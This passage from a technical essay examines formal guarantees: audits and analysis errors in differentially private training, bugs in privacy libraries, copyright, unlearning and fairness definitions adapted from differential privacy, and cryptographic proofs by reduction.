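In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the privacy loss from shuffling, extending their earlier work from one pass over the data to several. They analyse a simplified algorithm that publishes a noisy sum for each batch, which is the usual approach to analysing DP-SGD. In their example, every record contributes $-1$ except a target, which contributes $+1$ in one dataset and is blank, contributing 0, in the neighbouring dataset. With batches of four, an ordinary batch sums to $-4$, while the target's batch sums to $-2$ with the target present and $-3$ with it blank. The attacker looks for a batch whose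 sum stands out and checks by how much. Chua and colleagues can calculate the attacker's success rates without running an experiment, then use the definition of differential privacy to convert those rates into a lower bound, as in an audit.

Chua and colleagues then compared shuffling with Poisson sampling on 46 million records of online advertising data. At an epsilon of 5, shuffling can need much more noise than the Poisson calculation suggests. At very large epsilons, Poisson sampling needs more noise than shuffling. With equal noise, the two methods produced about equally good models, so shuffling has little advantage in quality to justify pairing it with a Poisson privacy calculation. They also built a practical way to do Poisson sampling on very large datasets.

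Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap by experiment, starting with the same kind of simplified algorithm. With 100 batches and a noise standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, the Poisson proof gives an epsilon of 0.73, but the audit measured at least 4.01. Given enough runs, their measurements matched the theoretical lower bounds for one pass.

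They then audited all 101 combinations of noise, batches and passes that they could extract from two papers on leading private models. One paper stated openly that it shuffled the data and reported Poisson guarantees. The other did not mention shuffling, but its code shuffled by default. About two-thirds of the settings had a substantial gap. These are among the largest gaps for each dataset:

| Dataset | Epsilon under the Poisson proof | Measured lower bound with shuffling |
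|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

An epsilon of 3 limits the factor on an attacker's odds to about 20, whereas 12.73 allows about 340,000.

However, these audits tested the published settings rather than the published models, and they gave the attacker control over every gradient in training, which would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues also audited small working networks, using an attacker who sees every update and can set the target's gradient plus one gradient in each of the other batches. For a network trained on pictures of clothing at a claimed epsilon of 1, they measured 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 they measured 0.96, which is within the claim. When the attacker could set only the target's gradient, the measurement stayed below the claimed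 epsilon in every setting.

The epsilon in those papers is a claim about every attacker, so one successful attacker refutes it, even if few realistic attackers could exploit the difference. A developer can instead claim protection only against realistic attackers, but that claim requires different evidence.

Some software departs even further from the proof by shuffling records only within a small buffer, or by forming batches and then shuffling their order. Where epsilon was supposed to be 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 0.29 for one version of buffered shuffling and 1.00 for shuffling whole batches. They found code that batches before shuffling in 290 files on GitHub, compared with about 10,800 that use the usual order. Those files were for ordinary training, so the count shows that the mistake is easy to make but doesn't measure how many privacy guarantees are broken.

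### Bugs in privacy libraries

Testing a privacy guarantee by training thousands of models takes a lot of computation and doesn't show where the mistake is. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) developed a test of the program's internals that takes less computation. A differentially private program combines components that add noise with ordinary code, and the private data should affect the results only through the noisy components.

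Their tool runs the program on one dataset and records the output of each noisy component. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random seed, reusing the recorded outputs instead of generating new ones. The ordinary code should behave identically in both runs. If it takes a different path, private data is reaching it without added noise. The tool also compares the inputs to each noisy component across the two runs. They should differ by no more than the declared *sensitivity*, the most that one record is supposed to change them. If they differ by more, the program is adding too little noise.

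The researchers tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 violations, in seven of the libraries:

| Library | Examples of what went wrong |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise | Cleaned the data to remove extreme values, then did the calculation on the uncleaned data |
| diffprivlib | Ignored a feature's upper bound when setting the noise for linear regression; read the list of possible classes from the private data |
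| Private-PGM | Underestimated how far one record can move a score |
| Synthcity | Compared a private value with a threshold without adding noise; set the noise to zero under some settings |
| MOSTLY AI | Ran two private calculations on a column but counted the privacy cost of one |
| dpmm | Read the range of possible values from the private data |
| Opacus | Used the exact number of records, which is private information under the convention it follows |

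A program that reads its list of classes from the data can reveal private information. If only one patient in a dataset has a rare diagnosis, the list reveals that such a patient is there, however much noise the rest of the program adds. The Private-PGM mistake seems to have been introduced when someone moved an algorithm into the library, since the original research code had the right value. The researchers also list an error in SmartNoise's tool for database queries, but it overstated the privacy loss, so it wasn't a leak.

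Cebere and colleagues found no violations in OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP or the part of Google's differential privacy library that they tested. These results don't rank the libraries, because they stopped testing each implementation at the first bug they found, and a clean result covers only the datasets and code paths they tried.

### A missing step in the analysis of DP-SGD

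The Opacus problem also affects the theory. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual analysis of DP-SGD leaves out a step. The analysis treats the result of each training step as a noisy sum of clipped gradients, but many implementations then divide this sum by the expected batch size, $Nq$, where $N$ is the number of records and $q$ is the sampling probability.

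Dividing by a fixed number is post-processing, which can't weaken the guarantee. But if one of two neighbouring datasets has an extra record, the divisor $N$ differs between them, and the noise is slightly less spread out for the larger dataset. This difference is hard to see in one coordinate of the gradient, but a network has thousands or millions of coordinates, all with noise of the same spread.

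With four records in one dataset and five in the other, the spread differs by a fifth. Someone who measures it across 26,000 coordinates can estimate it to within about half a percent, so they can easily tell the datasets apart. With 60,000 records, the difference is one part in 60,000. Even 1.5 million coordinates are far too few to detect that reliably in a single step, although they can still reveal more than a very strict guarantee allows.

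The correction is large in some of the cases that Wang and colleagues calculated. For an attacker who fails to detect the extra record half the time, the old analysis implies a false alarm rate above 40%, but the corrected guarantee allows a rate below 20%. They also audited the training steps of four published methods, and all four leaked more than the old analysis allows. These audits used datasets of four and five records and covered only one training step, because larger audits would have required too many resources. Wang and colleagues accept that an error in the analysis of one step doesn't by itself show that the epsilon for a full training run is too low, but the error does mean that this epsilon is calculated from an unjustified number.

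Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number, so the divisor is usually the same for both datasets. At a sampling probability of 0.005, it changes only once every 200 added records, for example when a dataset grows from 140,199 to 140,200 records. A differential privacy guarantee has to cover that pair too, and Wang and colleagues calculated that the pair's guarantee after 200 steps can be weaker than the one Opacus reports.

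The problem looks fairly simple to fix, either by making the number of records public or by defining the neighbouring dataset to have a blank in place of the missing record (as in both studies of shuffling). The expected batch size is then the same for both datasets, so dividing by it is harmless. The guarantee no longer hides the exact size of the dataset, but that will seldom matter for a dataset of millions of records.

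### When an audit finds nothing

A privacy guarantee covers every dataset, record and attack, but an auditor tests only a few of each. In the shuffling experiments, an auditor who used only the weakest attacker would have found nothing wrong, even though stronger attackers measured an epsilon several times the claimed value.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* how far the measured epsilon can fall while the proved epsilon stays the same. They added a filter to DP-SGD that scores the training examples and removes outliers. Because each example's score depends on the other examples only through the privately trained model, they can prove that the filter leaves epsilon unchanged. Without a filter, the best audits of DP-SGD get within about 30% of the proved epsilon under a range of threat models. With the filter, they ran a broad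 set of audits in which the attacker could plant an example and see only the final model. These audits measured an epsilon of about zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy.

The filtered algorithm may be much more private than its proof shows. Modi and colleagues say the other possibility is that current audits are too weak to measure its true epsilon. There is some reason to suspect the audits, because auditors usually plant mislabelled or strange examples, called canaries, which an outlier filter is good at removing. But the researchers also designed canaries to get past the filter, and still measured a lower epsilon than without it. They also say that a low measured value is not a formal guarantee. It describes how well the model resists current attacks, and may change when someone invents a better one.

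Even a weak audit of the usual kind requires training the model a thousand times, which nobody can afford for a large language model. One-run audits need only a single training run, in which each of many canaries is included or omitted at random. The auditor then guesses which ones were included. Annamalai and colleagues chose not to use one-run audits because the bounds these audits give for DP-SGD are too loose, even with powerful attackers.

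In an extreme case from Keinan and colleagues, an algorithm publishes only whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. It has no finite epsilon, but a one-run audit would measure an epsilon of zero if coin flips decided all the answers.

A guarantee that has survived a strong audit deserves more trust than one that rests on a proof alone. Rechecking the proof for Backpropagation Clipping would not have exposed a mistake in the code, but an audit that took a day of computing could. The audit was possible because differential privacy sets a numerical limit on what attackers can achieve, and because Stevens and colleagues had published their code and exact settings. Tramèr and colleagues praise them for publishing these and recommend audits even for methods with correct proofs. An audit adds trust only in the version of the algorithm that the auditor ran. Several earlier audits of DP-SGD found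 no violations, but Wang and colleagues point out that they tested the noisy sum without the division that follows it in much real software.

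## Does the definition of differential privacy still protect when the harm is not loss of privacy?

Researchers have adapted the with-and-without comparison in differential privacy to copyright infringement, data deletion, harmful answers and unfair decisions. Each adaptation needs something the original did not, such as a model assumed to be harmless or a measure of how similar two people are. Much of the protection depends on this addition, which has to come from outside the mathematics.

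### Copyright and the "safe" model

To win a copyright case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem therefore don't infringe each other's copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) base a definition on the access requirement. For each copyrighted work $C$, they assume a "safe" model, $\text{safe}_C$, trained without access to $C$. If the real model is hardly more likely than the safe one to produce a copy of $C$, then access to $C$ made little difference.

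Formally, a model $p$ is *$k$-near access-free* if, for every copyrighted work $C$, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k}\, \text{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

The same limit holds for any set of outputs, such as all texts substantially similar to $C$. Each extra bit of $k$ doubles the factor.

Suppose the safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a close copy of a poem. At $k = 10$ the factor is 1,024, so the real model may produce a copy at most about one time in a thousand. At $k = 20$ the factor is just over a million, so the bound is above 1 and excludes nothing. The bound can still be useful at a larger $k$ for a longer work, because a model that was not trained on the work is less likely to reproduce it by chance.

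Vyas and colleagues use this argument to defend a $k$ of about 500 in one of their experiments. They added many copies of two extra images, which they treated as copyrighted, to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. An ordinary image generator reproduced both. They then applied their protection and found no copies among 2,000 generated images. They estimate that a safe model would generate a given picture, pixel for pixel, with a probability of about $2^{-7680}$, so even after multiplying by $2^{500}$, the bound for an exact copy is below $2^{-7000}$. However, copyright also covers very similar pictures, which a safe model is much more likely to produce. The calculation doesn't include those, so the 2,000 samples are better evidence than the bound.

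Their simplest method splits the training data in two and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the probabilities the two models give it. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised work half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined model then never outputs either work, and $k$ is 1.

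This definition keeps the multiplicative limit from differential privacy but applies it to each answer instead of to the model. A model whose parameters contained its entire training set could still satisfy it, as long as it never output anything too similar to that data. Vyas and colleagues argue that this suits copyright. Copyright protects only the particular expression of an idea, whereas revealing a diagnosis violates privacy however it is worded. They also keep only the upper limit, because a model being *less* likely to copy is not a concern.

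The baseline also differs, because differential privacy compares an algorithm with itself, run on a neighbouring dataset. Here the developer chooses the safe model and has to make sure that it had no access to the work. If a book review in the training data quotes a poem in full, the model still has access to the poem after the poem's own page is deleted. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates, or grouping works by content or author and leaving out the whole group. They expect this to be approximate in practice.

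### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves in two ways that a model can satisfy the definition and still reproduce its training data word for word.

One way to recover the training data is to use many prompts. For example, a model could treat the prompt "$n$" as a request for the $n$th binary digit of its training data and always answer correctly. The safe model, which has no information about the data, guesses each digit correctly with probability 1/2, so the factor is 2 and $k$ is only 1. A user who asks for the digits in order can still recover all the data. At 8 bits per character, a line of 100 characters takes 800 prompts.

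The limits for separate prompts add up, here to 800 bits, and the definition doesn't limit the number of prompts. Differentially private training doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee covers any number of prompts.

The other way needs only one prompt, which describes a work's ideas without using any of its wording. Suppose the training method builds a lookup table that maps the ideas in each work to its full text. Given a description that fits only one work, the model trained on that work outputs it with certainty, while the other model gives every possible text, including this one, a tiny probability. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each text and rescales the results. The smaller probability is zero for every text except the stored one, so the combined model outputs that text with certainty. In Cohen's example, a summary of the advice in Dr. Seuss's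 *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* could produce the book.

This is consistent with the method's theorem, which gives a separate $k$ for each prompt. For this prompt, $k$ is so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Cohen calls a training method *tainted* if it lets users reproduce works whose wording they have never seen, and argues that no meaningful definition of copyright protection should allow such a method. Real developers don't build lookup tables for reproducing works, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may protect well in many natural settings. But there is also some experimental evidence against near access-freeness, because Li, Shen and Kawaguchi used repeated prompts to get copies from models with a similar protection. Cohen points out that their version of the algorithm differs from the original.

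### Does copyright law fit the definition?

The definition may also measure the wrong thing. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that such limits are both too strict and too lenient.

They are too strict because copyright law lets later authors use a work's ideas and facts, and sometimes its expression. The US Supreme Court sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew over a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" that borrowed much of the song. A model that had never encountered the song would be very unlikely to write such a parody, so a model whose outputs must stay close to that model's can't write one either.

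These definitions are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not on the photograph could still infringe Goldsmith's copyright. If the developer treats that model as safe for the photograph, the definition allows the infringement.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that choosing a safe model that has seen the song and uses it only lawfully doesn't fix the strictness. The real model has to stay close to the safe model for *every* protected work. If the safe model for some unrelated novel never saw the song, it would almost never produce the parody, and that is enough to block the parody. Lawful parodies get through only if all the safe models have seen the song.

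Cohen reports a sharper legal objection from Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann. They say a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Vyas and colleagues leave open whether courts will accept their comparison.

Cohen agrees that copyright does not reduce to privacy but calls this objection a straw man, because the aim is only to find conditions sufficient to prevent infringement. On this view, a definition that rules out some lawful output can still serve its purpose, as long as it is not so lenient that it allows infringement. That seems a good answer for a developer who wants to avoid infringing, but it would not help a court, because a model's output may be lawful even when the model fails a sufficient condition. Elkin-Koren and colleagues see a more modest legal use for such measures, as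 aids to judging how original a work is.

### Clean-room protection and its premises

Cohen's replacement is named after an engineering practice in which a team builds a compatible product from a description. Because the team never sees the original, it can't have copied it.

The definition uses a hypothetical model trained without some work $c$ or anything derived from it. A user is *$\beta$-blameless* if, for every such $c$, their chance of producing something substantially similar to $c$ with the corresponding model is at most $\beta$, whatever else they know. A training method is *$(\kappa, \beta)$-clean* if every $\beta$-blameless user of the real model has at most a probability $\kappa$ of copying any copyrighted work. The user's behaviour includes all their prompts and edits, so asking many times doesn't get around the limit.

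Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. If the dataset gives access to $N$ copyrighted works, the guarantee holds with

$$\kappa = (e^{\epsilon} N + 1)\beta + N\delta.$$

For each work in the data, private training can raise the chance of copying to at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times its clean-room value, plus $\delta$. Summing this bound over $N$ works gives most of the formula, and the extra $\beta$ covers works outside the dataset.

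The bound is weak because it sums over all the works. With an epsilon of 5, 200,000 works and a negligible delta, the bound on copying is about 3% for a user with a $\beta$ of one in a billion. For a $\beta$ of one in a million, the formula gives about 30, which is no limit, since a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a $\beta$ near one of these two values.

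In another example, Cohen says that someone writing a wedding toast who would tolerate a 10% risk needs a $\beta$ of about one in a million. The formula requires about three in a billion. Cohen's figure seems to leave out the factor $e^{\epsilon}$, which is about 148 here. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest and expects better bounds for users who work with a narrow set of ideas.

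The premises are also hard to satisfy. Cohen thinks experts could build a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items at some expense, and that this might be enough for fine-tuning. But he calls a golden dataset large enough to pretrain a foundation model "hopeless". Nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless. Cohen's main reason for thinking people can be blameless is that they avoid copying every day despite constant exposure to copyrighted work.

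So the protection now depends on an assumption about the user instead of one about a safe model. Cohen suggests assigning responsibility without testing that assumption. The provider would pay for an infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts can determine by examining the data.

### Certified unlearning

Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people a right to have their personal data erased. If a model has already learned from a record, the record still influences the model after it is deleted from the database. Retraining the model without the record would remove that influence, but is too expensive to do for every request. *Machine unlearning* edits the existing model instead.

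*Certified unlearning* requires the edited model to be statistically close to a retrained one. Let $M$ be the edited model and $A$ the model retrained on the remaining data. Both are random, because training and editing involve random choices. The requirement is that for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M \in T] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[A \in T] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[A \in T] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M \in T] + \delta.$$

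Unlearning guarantees use the same inequalities as differential privacy but apply them to fewer comparisons. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) explain in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that unlearning has to hide what the developer removed, not what remains.

A guarantee that covers only unlearning can require much less noise than differential privacy. Suppose an analyst publishes the median of a list of salaries between zero and a million. In the worst case, half of the salaries are zero and half are a million, so one extra person can change the median greatly, and differential privacy has to add enough noise to hide that change. For unlearning, only the actual remaining list matters. Removing ten people can shift the median by only about five places in that list, which is usually a small change. However, the unlearning guarantee does not protect the privacy of the people who remain.

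A differentially private model already satisfies the definition for the deletion of any single record, with no editing at all. Other methods first make an edit that approximates retraining and then add noise to hide the error. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, give the usual rule. If the edited parameters are within a distance $\Delta$ of the retrained ones, the noise added to each parameter needs a standard deviation of at least

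$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}.$$

With epsilon at 1 and delta at $10^{-5}$, the noise added to each parameter has a standard deviation of about $4.8\Delta$. In a model with a million parameters, the total length of the noise would be around $4,800\Delta$, so the model stays useful only if the edit is extremely accurate.

Proving that $\Delta$ is small requires further assumptions. A common method, the Newton update, uses the slope and curvature of the model's error to estimate where retraining would have ended up. The original proofs assumed that the error is *convex*, meaning roughly that it forms a single valley with one lowest point. A neural network's error isn't convex, so later proofs add a strong regularising term that makes it convex near the current model. They also assume that the error changes smoothly.

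Guo and Cao criticise another premise, that the deleted records are a random sample of the training data. Real deletion requests may come mostly from one country or concern one sensitive topic. The remaining data then differs systematically from the original, the estimate gets worse, and the proved limit on $\Delta$ can become vacuous. The method then has to add enough noise to ruin the model. Guo and Cao propose taking several smaller steps, each within a region where the estimate is reliable.

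A separate problem arises when an observer has both the original and the edited model. Heinzler and colleagues note that comparing the two can reveal information about the deleted data, even though the edited model alone would not.

### Residual knowledge after a certified deletion

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of deleted images by making small random changes to them. It defines *residual knowledge* as the edited model's chance of recognising an altered image divided by the retrained model's chance. A ratio above 1 suggests that the edited model has kept something from the deleted image.

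In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Hsu and colleagues deleted half the training images of one class. More than 7% of the deleted images showed residual knowledge when altered by amounts almost too small to see. The problem occurred across existing unlearning methods, most of which have no certificate for networks of this kind. They also argue mathematically that some disagreement between the edited and retrained models is unavoidable when images have many pixels, even with a certificate.

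This result does not by itself refute certified unlearning. Hsu and colleagues themselves state that statistical closeness survives any post-processing, including a search for altered images. The certificate compares two *distributions* of models, whereas their experiment compares particular models. Two networks retrained from different random starting points would also disagree on some altered images, and each would do better on some of them. The 7% is therefore most informative when compared with the same figure for two retrained models.

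The experiment shows that a certificate provides little information about whether a particular edited model matches a particular retrained one. Hsu and colleagues propose training the edited model to fail on altered versions of the deleted images, but they warn that this can make the edited model easier to distinguish from a retrained one. A developer may therefore have to choose between removing visible traces and satisfying the definition.

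### When a retrained model is the wrong standard

For someone exercising a right to erasure, a model retrained without their data is a sensible baseline, because it is the model that would exist if the developer had never used that data. It may still reveal something about them that it learned from other sources, but their own record no longer contributes.

The same baseline works badly when the goal is to stop a model from producing something. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the retrained network had never seen the deleted images, but it still classified about 91% of them correctly because it had learned from the other images in the class. An image classifier should generalise like this, but if the deleted data were documents describing something dangerous, a retrained model could still infer the dangerous content from the documents that remained.

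The definition can even require the edited model to keep a dangerous ability. Suppose a retrained model would answer some dangerous question correctly 20% of the time. With epsilon at 0.1 and a negligible delta, the second inequality requires the edited model to answer it correctly at least 18% of the time, so an edit that removed the ability completely would not satisfy the definition.

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) prompted CommonCanvas, an image generator trained on openly licensed pictures, and got recognisable images of SpongeBob SquarePants. Retraining the model without unlicensed images would change nothing, because its developers had already left them out.

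Alkhatib and colleagues also argue that a small change in a model's parameters can cause a large change in its behaviour. When they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, a relative change of at most 2% in the parameters, accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. This is a good reason not to judge unlearning by the distance between two sets of parameters. It is a weaker argument against certified unlearning, because the certificate limits the probability of every set of models and therefore of every behaviour. However, the certificate can't make the retrained model's behaviour acceptable.

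They propose certifying outputs directly, using a *grading function* that scores each output and a threshold that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. An unlearning method meets their definition if the edited model gives acceptable outputs at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the time on the data to be kept, and unacceptable outputs at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time on the data to be forgotten. For example, a developer could aim to certify that a system reveals a user's private information at most 1% of the time. This requires no retrained model, and outsiders with suitable test data can check the claim.

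This protection depends on the grading function, so someone still has to decide what counts as private, infringing or dangerous. It also depends on the test data resembling real use. A model that produces harmful output on 1% of ordinary prompts may still produce it every time on one particular prompt, and a determined attacker will look for that prompt. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that deliberate probing can break the assumption that tests resemble real use, and point to statistical methods that tolerate some mismatch between the two.

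They also accept that a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy the GDPR, which regulates how companies process data, so they want research on both kinds of guarantee. That seems right, since a deletion request and a dangerous capability require different guarantees.

### Limits on what a user can infer

A limit on single outputs can still miss harm that builds up over several acceptable answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose to limit what a user learns from all the answers together. The developer starts with a set of harmful questions and specifies which answers to each would count as forbidden knowledge. If a user gave the correct answer probability $p_0$ before using the model and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

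$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The factor $p_1$ at the front gives more weight to a user who ends up confident. Without it, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count the same as a rise from 10% to 90%. With it, the first counts as about 0.03 bits and the second as about 2.9 bits. Glukhov and colleagues' safety condition, *information censorship*, limits the expected leakage over a fixed number of interactions.

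The adapted definition still limits what an observer can learn, but it replaces differential privacy's comparison between neighbouring datasets with a list of harmful questions and the user's prior belief. It gives no protection for questions missing from the list. It also requires an assumption about the user's prior belief, which differential privacy does not. Someone whose belief rises from 50% to 90% gains only about 0.8 bits, so a limit calculated for an expert can understate what a novice would learn.

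Repeated use is also harder to handle. Suppose one answer is a suitably chosen random number and another is a secret number plus that random number. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the secret, but the two together reveal it completely. We therefore can't add the limits on what each answer reveals unless each limit also holds for someone who knows the earlier answers. Glukhov and colleagues' composition bound is non-adaptive, so it covers questions fixed in advance, but in an ordinary conversation people choose their next question after reading the last answer.

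Glukhov and colleagues argue that the approach measures the harm developers worry about, which checking each answer can miss. They also prove that limiting the leakage makes the model less useful. This affects everyone, because the same information often serves harmless purposes.

### Treating similar people similarly

The best-known adaptation outside privacy concerns discrimination. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues considered a decision-maker, such as a lender, who assigns each person $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over outcomes. Their definition, now usually called *individual fairness*, requires that for every two people $x$ and $y$,

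$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, and $D$ measures how different their chances are. Suppose two loan applicants are at a distance of 0.1, and $D$ is the gap between their chances of approval. A lender who approves one with probability 50% must then approve the other with probability between 40% and 60%.

The usual definition of differential privacy, with delta at zero, is a special case of the inequality. Datasets take the place of people, $d$ is epsilon times the number of records in which two datasets differ, and $D$ is the largest logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome under each.

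We can measure how much two datasets differ by counting the records that differ, but there is no such count for two loan applicants. Suppose they have the same income, but one took five years off work to care for a relative. Whether a lender may treat them differently is a moral question, and someone must answer it before applying the inequality. If the distance $d$ gives weight to postcodes, a lender that avoids poor neighbourhoods may satisfy the definition. If $d$ is 1 for every pair of people, every lender satisfies it, so the guarantee is vacuous.

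Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that finding the measure is the hard part. They suggested that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be open to public debate. A defender can fairly say that every lender already makes such judgements, and that writing them down exposes them to criticism. But a lender that calls its system "provably fair" without publishing and defending its measure tells the public almost nothing.

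Small differences can also add up. In a hiring process with ten independent rounds, one candidate might always pass while a similar candidate passes each round with probability 90%. Every round keeps their chances of passing within 0.1 of each other, but the second candidate gets through all ten only 35% of the time.

### Which properties survive

Some adaptations keep more of differential privacy's main strengths than others. Copyright has two rows in the table because clean-room protection, when it comes from differentially private training, keeps much more of those strengths than near access-freeness does.

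| Adaptation | Any side knowledge | Composition | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near access-freeness | Partly: a prompt based on a work's ideas can make $k$ too large to help | Weakly: $k$ adds up with every prompt, with no ceiling | Yes for an answer, no for the model's parameters |
| Clean-room protection through private training | Yes, if the user remains blameless despite that knowledge | Yes: covers any number of prompts to one model | Yes: covers the user's own edits, if the user is blameless |
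| Certified unlearning | Partly: fails if the observer also has the original model | Not automatically: the definition covers one request of limited size | Yes |
| Limits on harmful information | No: depends on assumed prior beliefs | Only for questions fixed in advance | Yes, for a user who already draws every valid inference |
| Individual fairness | Not applicable: there is no attacker | Partly: differences add up over independent decisions | Yes, if later steps use only the outcome and not the person's details |

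## What does a cryptographic proof of security promise, and on what does it depend?

A typical cryptographic proof guarantees that an attacker with limited computing power can hardly do better than guess, provided that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Nobody has proved that any of the problems used in public-key cryptography is hard.

### The security game

Cryptographers define security as a game between an adversary and a challenger who runs the scheme honestly. For public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the key's owner can decrypt, a common version has four steps:

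1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger flips a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

An adversary that guesses blindly wins half the time, so an adversary's *advantage* is its chance of winning minus 1/2. An adversary that wins 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The scheme is secure if every adversary with a feasible amount of computation has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks towards zero very quickly as keys get longer.

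Letting the adversary choose the messages covers attackers who already know almost everything about a message, for instance that it is either "north" or "south". It also exposes flaws that are easy to miss. For example, the simplest form of RSA, a widely used public-key method, always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The adversary can therefore encrypt both messages with the public key, compare the results with the challenge and win every time. A scheme cannot pass this test unless it uses fresh randomness for each encryption.

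### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure by showing how to turn any successful adversary into a solver for a problem believed to be hard. The security proof for ElGamal encryption is a short example.

The proof relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem being hard. Let $g$ be a public number in a suitable system of finite arithmetic, and let $a$ and $b$ be secret random exponents. The problem is to tell from $g^a$, $g^b$ and a third number $T$ whether $T$ is $g^{ab}$ or a random power of $g$.

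In ElGamal, the secret key is $a$ and the public key is $g^a$. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender picks a random $b$ and sends $g^b$ together with $m \cdot g^{ab}$. The receiver uses $a$ to compute $g^{ab}$ from $g^b$, then divides by it to recover $m$.

Suppose an adversary wins the game 60% of the time. Someone with a Diffie–Hellman problem can play the challenger, using $g^a$ as the public key and sending $g^b$ and $m \cdot T$ as the encryption of the chosen message. If $T$ is $g^{ab}$, this is a genuine encryption and the adversary guesses correctly 60% of the time. If $T$ is random, then $m \cdot T$ is random too and contains no information about $m$, so the adversary guesses correctly only 50% of the time. Answering "$g^{ab}$" when the adversary is right and "random" when it is wrong therefore solves the Diffie–Hellman problem more often than chance.

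This argument is a *reduction*. It covers every adversary, but it leaves open whether the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard.

### How much a loose reduction leaves

The ElGamal reduction is *tight*, meaning the solver does about as well as the adversary with about the same effort. Many reductions are much looser. In a signature scheme called full-domain hash, the signer scrambles a message into a number with a public hash function, then applies a secret RSA operation to that number. In the original proof, by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, the solver must guess in advance which of the forger's hash computations will lead to the forgery. If the forger computes $2^{60}$ hashes, the guess is right about one time in $2^{60}$, so solving the RSA problem this way takes about $2^{60}$ times as much work as forging.

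A common estimate is that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about $2^{112}$ operations. The proof then guarantees only that a forgery takes at least

$$2^{112} / 2^{60} = 2^{52}$$

operations, which a computer doing a billion a second would finish in 52 days.

In 2000, Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better proof for the same scheme. The loss in his proof depends on how many signatures the forger obtains from the real signer. With $2^{30}$ signatures, or about a billion, the proof guarantees $2^{82}$ operations, which would take the same computer about 150 million years. The earlier figure of 52 days came from the older proof, not from any known attack on the scheme. But a developer in 1999 who wanted the theorem itself to guarantee $2^{112}$ operations would have needed a key more than twice as long.

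### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes criticised this style of work in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) and a series of later papers. They prefer the term "reductionist argument" because "proof" suggests certainty, while the theorems are conditional. They also object to loose reductions. For example, they calculated that a proof for the Blum–Blum–Shub random number generator, at recommended sizes, rules out only attackers who take less than one operation, so it guarantees nothing.

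Proofs can also be wrong. Cryptographers believed for several years that OAEP, a standard way to prepare messages for RSA encryption, had a general proof of security. Victor Shoup then found a gap in the proof. Other cryptographers repaired it for RSA, though with a looser reduction.

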